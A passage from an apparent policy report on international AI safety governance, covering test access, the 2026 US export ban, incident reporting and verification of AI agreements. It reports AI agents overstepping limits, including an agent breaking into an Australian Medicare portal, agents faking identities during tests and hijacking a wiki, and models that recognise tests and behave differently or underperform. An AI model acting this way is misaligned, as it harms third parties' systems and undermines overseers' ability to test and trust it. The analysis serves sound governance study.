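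A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may do something harmful that it wouldn't do if the consequences were real. Testers can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers can't yet measure that reliably. Repeating the test at ten institutes doesn't fix this problem if the model recognises the test every time.

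Cooperation could make this worse, because if every institute uses the same software and practice networks, a model that learns to recognise one test may recognise them all. The members could reduce that risk by agreeing on how to score and report tests while each builds some private tasks, as Britain did for most of its cyber challenges in 2024. This would make their scores harder to compare, but it would also make it harder for a model to behave well only during tests.

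## What governments need from AI companies

Governments depend on AI companies for access to models and for timely reports of incidents. Two institutes can agree on prompts, budgets and scoring for a test, but only the developer can let them run it on a model it has not released. Developers also hold the records of what their AI agents do, so they are often the first to find out that an agent has broken into somebody's computer.

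### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. It lets a tester check whether a model's safeguards stop ordinary misuse, but it doesn't reliably show what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous cyber requests and block them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. A tester who ignored the notices would partly be measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

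At the next level, the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards or none. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted organisations. An institute with both versions can measure the model's abilities on the less restricted one and the strength of the safeguards on the other.

The deepest level is internal information, such as how a company trained a model, how it guards the weights and what its agents have done on its own computers. Some dangers are visible only in this information. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching its own records, and tests of its public models would not have revealed it.

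Nobody has settled how much access outside evaluators need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for them without defining it. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. It also warns against overvaluing early access, because tests before release only partly show how much a model would help in a real operation.

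### Testing by agreement

The British institute has no legal power to make companies provide their models, but voluntary cooperation can still allow extensive testing. Before Fable 5's launch, the institute, the US government and several private organisations helped Anthropic attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

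A company can also withhold access without giving a reason. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first, although similar American organisations had access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, says this was the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic did not respond to IT Pro before publication. The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

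It is unclear whether Washington influenced Anthropic's decision, because the first reports that the White House wanted models held back from British testers came about three weeks later. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

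The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The European Union has gone some way towards this with Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, which let the EU's AI Office demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Companies that fear a fine may do only what the law requires.

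Australia is trying to keep testing, done by its institute, separate from enforcement, which a planned regulator would handle. Companies may still worry that the institute will pass their secrets to the regulator. For now, the institute relies on arrangements such as the memorandum with Anthropic that the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April. The government describes these arrangements as high-level and not legally binding. Anthropic says it will share findings on its models' emerging abilities and risks with the institute and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

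The British institute does not seem to have published its terms with developers, which determine whether it may share its results with Australia. A direct arrangement with Anthropic can avoid this problem, because Australia can ask the company for the findings without Britain having to break a confidence. However, Anthropic then decides which findings to share, and a country without such an arrangement still has to rely on what Britain is allowed to pass on.

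### How Anthropic rationed Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company said that AI models could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It therefore set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model first so that they could repair their own systems. The Decoder reports that the inner circle was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and that 40 other organisations also had access.

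Anthropic briefed the US Commerce Department and the US civilian cyber security agency before it announced Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency got access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had the model early enough to publish test results on 13 April. Mythos Preview succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). The institute is not a regulator, despite that headline.

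Most other European governments had little more than the announcement. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber security agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test. Britain's working relationship with the company seems to have mattered more than its membership of the Five Eyes alliance, since Australia, also a member, did not join the programme until June.

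On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing from roughly 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief cites a Financial Times report, based on one unnamed source, that the countries included the other four Five Eyes members, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cyber security agency reportedly got access too. A listed country's government may not have had the model, since the only user there could have been a power company or a hospital group. However, the Australian Signals Directorate confirmed to Information Age that the expansion included the Australian government.

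People disagree about whether Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify rationing. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But detecting one flaw is much easier than carrying out a whole attack, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack. Rationing gave the chosen organisations time to fix flaws, while everyone else depended on their suppliers being among those chosen.

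### The American ban of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of government testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI adds that American agencies would see the most capable models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for including a model is classified.

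Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter.

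The export controls did not exempt allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a licence requirement for every foreign person, "regardless of country or end use", as unprecedented. According to Chatham House, the ban shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, and the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so some foreign organisations may have kept the older Mythos Preview. The UK–Australia memorandum, then 18 days old, offered no protection from the ban.

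The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also said that researchers at the American testing body had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

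The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners", all American organisations, from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fortune (2026) also reported, citing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

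Lifting the ban did not settle whether the government had the power to impose it. The Commerce Department had treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Unless a court or Congress rules out this use of export controls, allies have to plan for the possibility of losing access to a model overnight.

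After the ban, Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. Anthropic's list of commitments includes nothing similar for allies. Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models or their own.

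### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June, a week into the American ban on foreign users, an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme.

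| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
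| 14 September | The agency starts checking whether the flaw is real, and works overnight | 87 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

In the email, OpenAI said its model had used the public reporting page to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

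The email resembled one an outside researcher would send to report a flaw. But the government also needed to know that an AI agent had already used the flaw, and a public tips inbox was a poor channel for reporting that. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that did not hear about this for nine days.

Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Hollingworth also reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, described officials as furious about the delay. The government set up a taskforce and the rapid review that led to its plan for a regulator. It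 intends to introduce the AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What could have brought earlier notice

The UK–Australia memorandum could hardly have helped, because it put no duty on OpenAI and there is no sign that British officials knew about the breach. Australia's published memorandum with Anthropic did not cover OpenAI and was not binding.

Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the worst cases. Organisations must also report certain leaks of personal information they hold. But these duties fall on the victim, and Services Australia did not know it was one. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how criminal and privacy law may apply to intrusions by AI. Even if criminal law applies, it punishes intruders and does not normally require them to report themselves.

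Laws elsewhere require developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a 2025 California law generally gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents to a state agency. Both laws define these incidents mainly by grave harm, such as deaths, and OpenAI had found no such harm. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, it would have gone to EU or California officials, who had no duty to tell the Australian government.

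It therefore seems that no existing rule clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia sooner. A new one could have saved some of the 83 days. Assuming that OpenAI first identified the breach on 12 August, the latest date that Information Age's account allows, different deadlines would have had these effects:

| Deadline for telling the affected government | Latest date of notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
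| 15 days after the developer identifies the breach | 27 August | 14 |
| 72 hours after the developer identifies it | 15 August | 26 |
| 24 hours after the developer identifies it | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours after the breach itself | 22 June | 80 |

Tightening the deadline from 72 hours to 24 saves only two days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything, so a duty to monitor agents while they work would have helped much more than a shorter deadline. The last row is achievable only with such monitoring. A named government contact who answers at night would also have shortened the nine days the news took to travel through Canberra.

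### The nuclear comparison

The best-known international rule on reporting accidents came out of a similar failure. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the government announced the accident. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October.

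The convention applies when a nuclear accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The state where it happens must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and send further information as it becomes available, such as weather conditions and radiation measurements. Each state also names an authority to send and receive these warnings. The convention sets no fines, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

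An AI version of the 1986 nuclear accident convention could copy its contact points, early first notice and later updates, but would have trouble copying the rest. The convention binds states, which can expect to hear about an accident quickly because they license and inspect reactors. An American duty to warn Australia would not have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI itself had not found the breach. Governments would first need national laws that require developers to look for incidents and report them.

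Radiation is also easier to detect. Swedish instruments picked it up from across a border within two days, whereas Services Australia did not notice the intrusion in 83 days. Working out whom to warn about radiation is easier too, because forecasters can follow the wind. An AI agent can reach servers in a dozen countries in an afternoon, and the developer may have to trace who owns each one. Warning neighbouring countries about a radioactive cloud does not help anyone make another, but sharing details of an unrepaired software flaw can help the next attacker.

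The threshold for reporting is the hardest part to copy. Scientists can measure a radiation dose, but they have no similar unit for the seriousness of an AI incident. A rule limited to serious harm would have left out the Medicare breach, even though the same method might have exposed patient records on another server. But requiring companies to report every unauthorised action would overwhelm governments.

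Nuclear authorities have used a seven-level severity scale since 1990, and AI companies have started work on something similar for jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a framework with four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Incidents would need other criteria, such as whose systems an agent entered and whether it tried to hide. If governments agreed on a scale, they could at least set the same threshold.

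### New measures in Britain and the United States

On 12 October 2026, the British government said it would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of the rules around its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government had not yet settled the details.

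Those details will decide how useful the rules are to other countries. When ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, it gave the organisations it covers 24 hours to file a first report and 72 hours to file a full one. If the duty stays with hospitals and utilities, Britain will have the same gap as Australia, because victims can't report incidents they haven't noticed. If Britain extends the duty to developers, it could also learn about incidents abroad. It would then need legal permission to warn the country concerned, and a contact there.

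The United States chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- the company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure they don't break into other systems;
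- an internal team checks that this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too;
- a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

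The accord affects other governments indirectly. Better monitoring might have caught the Medicare breach in June instead of August, and the time between those months was the longest part of the delay. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes telling a foreign government that an agent has entered its systems. Australia could fill part of this gap by requiring companies to give the auditors' findings to its new regulator.

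### Why companies hold back

Companies have good security reasons to limit access, since any extra tester might leak a model, misuse it or make a mistake. In the accident the British institute disclosed, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol created false online identities to get into secure systems during its tests, Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. This is more a reason to test carefully than to refuse testing. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let testers connect to it, so they never hold the weights. Anthropic has promised to have its technical staff work alongside American government evaluators, and it could offer allies the same. Any duty to report incidents should also apply to the institutes.

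Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding internal information than for withholding news of a break-in. A rival would like to know how OpenAI trains its agents, or how an unreleased model scores. But in its email to Services Australia, OpenAI explained in a few sentences how the model had got in and what it had read. That was enough to start repairs without revealing how OpenAI had built the model.

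Early findings are often wrong, which makes companies reluctant to report them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If only one run in ten million looked suspicious, a billion runs would produce 100 alerts, and staff would have to check each one to learn whether an agent had broken in. Two-stage reporting deals with much of this problem. The company would first send a short, confidential notice that something may have happened, and then confirm or withdraw it. Checking a false alarm would take Services Australia a few hours, whereas the server stayed open to the same attack for months.

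The June ban points to another reason, fear of how a government will react. A company that expects an early report to bring a sudden ban has a reason to report late. Within days of Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reaching officials, Anthropic had lost the use of its newest product. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

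Aviation offers one way to reduce that fear. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, which gives investigators information they would otherwise miss. AI companies would probably also need to be penalized for failing to report. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters broke the story that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and some employees said they had known for weeks. The Australian government does not seem to have said whether companies that report promptly to its planned regulator will face smaller penalties.

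## Declarations by many states and proposals for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, Anthony Albanese joined other leaders in calling for governments to share reports of serious AI incidents. His office had learned of the Medicare breach about two days earlier. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, gives the text of the call and its first signatories.

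The Call is a *political declaration*, a joint public statement of what leaders think should happen. Parliaments don't ratify such declarations, courts can't enforce them, and a leader's successor may drop one without notice. Signing one mainly commits a leader to defend the position in public. Journalists, opposition parties and other governments can also quote it when that leader acts differently.

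A declaration can matter even if it isn't a treaty. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was expressly not a treaty. It included promises on human rights, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups to record how their governments broke them. Follow-up conferences gave other states a regular chance to raise those cases. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the fall of communist governments in 1989. The Call does not provide for follow-up meetings, so any pressure to keep to it has to come from elsewhere.

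### The Call for Control

The leaders make requests of three groups:

- *Companies* should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to assess the risks.
- *Governments and regional organisations* should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and to evaluations it can trust.
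- *UN member states* should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

It is odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, because only a government can compel an unwilling company to test. Australia has since gone furthest among the signatories with its November plan for a regulator, although the Medicare breach probably did more to prompt that plan than the Call did. The leaders ask states only to "explore" the idea of an international institution. They don't define a capability threshold, a serious incident or sufficient access, and each definition would take long negotiations.

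The launch list has 22 signatories: six presidents, twelve prime ministers or chancellors, three foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission. Two are from Finland, so the list covers 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list was still open, so counts from different days may differ.

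Only five of the G20's 19 countries were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

Britain's absence is harder to explain because its aims are similar. It may have wanted to stay acceptable to Washington as a mediator. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker that same week.

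### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, a smaller group made more specific promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call, which the new declaration cites as part of its groundwork. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as did four civil society groups, including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the list, which remains open to new signatories.

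The companies' signatures partly make up for the absence of the American government. OpenAI can promise to publish a test result even if the government hasn't signed. But it may not be able to keep that promise if the government objects, since the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold models from British testers.

The signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out loss of control and misuse for cyber-attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared repository that anyone can use.

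Suppose Canadian and Dutch testers both run a cyber test on a new model. At present, one team might report the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and the other the share solved in ten. A standard format could require both figures, along with the model version, the state of the safeguards and any access the testers gave by mistake. A hospital in Nairobi could then compare the results without writing to either team. Agreeing on the format would be difficult, because the International Network's members could not agree on how flexible such a template should be, and the Paris signatories are a more varied group.

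The term "non-sensitive" could let a company withhold any embarrassing score by deciding that it is sensitive. The declaration also suggests that the repository could hold protocols for *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Full protocols would help real attackers too, so general methods and summaries are safer to share.

Another commitment is to ensure strict compliance, checked by independent outsiders, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. The burden on a company depends on how demanding its country's standards are, and a developer whose government has set few standards promises very little.

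The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018, also had states, companies and civil society groups as signatories. The United States joined only in 2021, after a change of president.

### The case for global rules, and the American answer

The leaders who signed the Call cite forecasts, but they also write that AI systems have already bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Competition adds to the case for common rules, because a developer that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

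Heads of AI companies have said much the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the UN Security Council on 23 September that "we could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that the world could not leave the problem to the companies.

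The AI companies' appeal for rules deserves some suspicion, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put smaller rivals out of business. They have also been less clear about who should be in charge. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States. A UN body would instead share control among many countries.

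The day before the Security Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure. Three weeks before these speeches, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

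Trump opposes global bodies but not all controls. Within a week of the speech, he signed the accord under which six American companies accept outside audits. A defender of his position could argue that the United States can supervise its own companies faster than 190 countries could, and that an international inspectorate would expose American trade secrets and might slow American companies while Chinese ones evaded it. The point about speed is the strongest. The argument is less persuasive for countries such as Australia, which bear the consequences of American mistakes but have no say in American supervision.

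The position may also be less settled than it appears from the speeches. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy but was internally divided.

### China and the countries without frontier companies

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against forming technology cliques that force other countries to take sides, and said every country should be free to choose its own AI. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

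Openness partly serves Chinese interests, because Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing their models' weights. It also benefits countries that can't afford American subscriptions or fear losing access to American models. But open weights would be the hardest case for an institution that wanted to restrict dangerous abilities.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, disagree about both whether a global body should exist and what it should do.

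The United States and China have managed narrow agreements before. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required neither side to give up anything it wanted to keep, and it included no way to check compliance. A July 2026 briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, described the two countries as moving further apart.

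Many other governments worry about being left out. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained at the UN that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality without proper preparation. France hopes to develop frontier AI, but President Emmanuel Macron shared some of the concern and wanted every region to be able to "audit these models rather than depend on a handful of private actors".

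The American ban of June 2026 gave grounds for these worries by cutting off foreign users of two models overnight. The Call tries to address these concerns with promises of access to expertise and evaluation, which may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a firmer version of the same bargain. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons accepted inspections and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps them use. An AI institution might offer members early access to defensive tools and test results in return for accepting common rules.

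Some campaigners think all of this is too weak. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make companies liable for harm. Aguirre also wanted a halt to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI with little human involvement, and wanted non-compliant companies barred from national markets. Individual countries could do most of this without waiting for the UN, but a halt in one country would not stop such research in another.

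### What an institution would have to do

The Call names three functions, and each needs more machinery than its authors describe.

To set standards, the institution would have to turn "capability threshold" into something testers can measure. A cyber threshold might be that a model takes over an unattended office network of a specified kind, without human help, in at least five of ten attempts. Technical staff would have to revise the threshold often, because networks and defences change. States would also have to decide whether adopting it requires consensus or only a majority. A consensus rule would let any member, including the United States, block it, while under majority voting the countries where the AI companies are based might stay out of the institution.

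The institution could convene states only after learning that a model had crossed the line. Suppose an American developer's unreleased model passes the test. The developer would tell the American institute, which would tell the international secretariat, which would call a meeting. But either the company or the government could withhold the result. At the meeting, members might share advice on defences, ask the developer to delay release, or do nothing. The Call does not indicate which powers they would have.

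The IAEA's board can report a country that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council, where China, the United States and the other three permanent members each have a veto. If an AI institution copied this arrangement, enforcement would be weakest against China and the United States, where most frontier AI development takes place.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to rely less on the Security Council. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Members would then restrict trade in AI products and AI hardware with countries that failed. Aviation works somewhat similarly. An international agency audits how well governments supervise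 their airlines, and some countries bar airlines from places with poor supervision. The plan is appealing because international inspectors would rarely need to handle a company's secrets. The sanction is its weak point, because the United States and China know that few governments could do without AI from either country.

The UN already has parts of a system. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and can tell governments what the science supports, but it has no right to enter laboratories. On the day the Call appeared, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres wants to add a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight.

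### How could anyone verify the rules?

*Verification* means checking that others follow a rule without relying on their word. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists ten methods, from satellite images to inspections. Most of them track computing hardware because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas.

A rule might require states to declare every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and have the resulting model tested. A top AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, a run at the threshold would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts.

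#### Declarations

The simplest approach is for each state to declare its large data centres and training runs. Other governments can check these declarations against satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. An undeclared site that draws 40 megawatts would be hard to hide for long.

Relying only on states' declarations works better for catching careless violators than determined ones. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. States later agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information.

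The sites needed to hide a training run are also getting smaller. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, which may have quickened since, the run that needed 30,000 chips would need 3,750 after two years, or three halvings, and would draw about five megawatts. A fixed computing threshold therefore catches less each year, and lowering it to compensate would catch more harmless work.

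#### Inspection of data centres

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, check their serial numbers and see how they are connected, but finding out what the chips have been computing is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors would rerun short pieces of the run to check that the logged training leads from one fingerprint to the next.

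Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret project used a tenth of the chips at a site, a sample of 44 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing every time is 0.9 to the power of 44, or just under 1 percent. If the project used one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need a sample of about 460 for the same probability. These figures assume that inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with the records.

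#### Monitoring of chips

Chips could also report their own location and activity. One proposal uses the speed of light to check where a chip is. If a trusted server sends a signal and gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. This would help reveal smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what a chip is being used for. Other proposals would have a chip count its operations, or would prevent it from joining a very large cluster without a licence.

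The main obstacle is trust, because a government that buys foreign chips has to believe that the monitoring feature does only what the seller claims. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, which the company denied. Old chips without the feature would stay in use for years, and a state with skilled engineers and physical possession of a chip might be able to disable the feature.

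| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Large sites and runs that conflict with other evidence | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared chips and, with reliable records, undeclared training | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
| Location checks on chips | Smuggled or diverted hardware | How anyone uses it |
| Usage reports from chips | Very large runs | Old or tampered chips, and efficient small runs |
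| Experts and whistleblowers inside companies | Concealed tests, incidents and risky research | Whatever staff don't see or dare not report |

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development by combining six largely independent approaches, three relying on chips or devices attached to them and three on people. They cautioned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested.

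Counting chips would not have helped with the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation even if the company had declared every data centre and training run. For that sort of danger, people inside the company are more useful than external instruments. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Even with full access, experts who could report only what the company permits would not give other countries much assurance, so their contracts would have to let them warn governments.

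Two problems have no good solution yet. A model that detects a test may perform below its actual ability, in which case even an honest developer will report a wrong result. Once a company has published a model's weights, people can run copies anywhere, so inspectors have no single site to inspect.

### Do small agreements lead to a large one?

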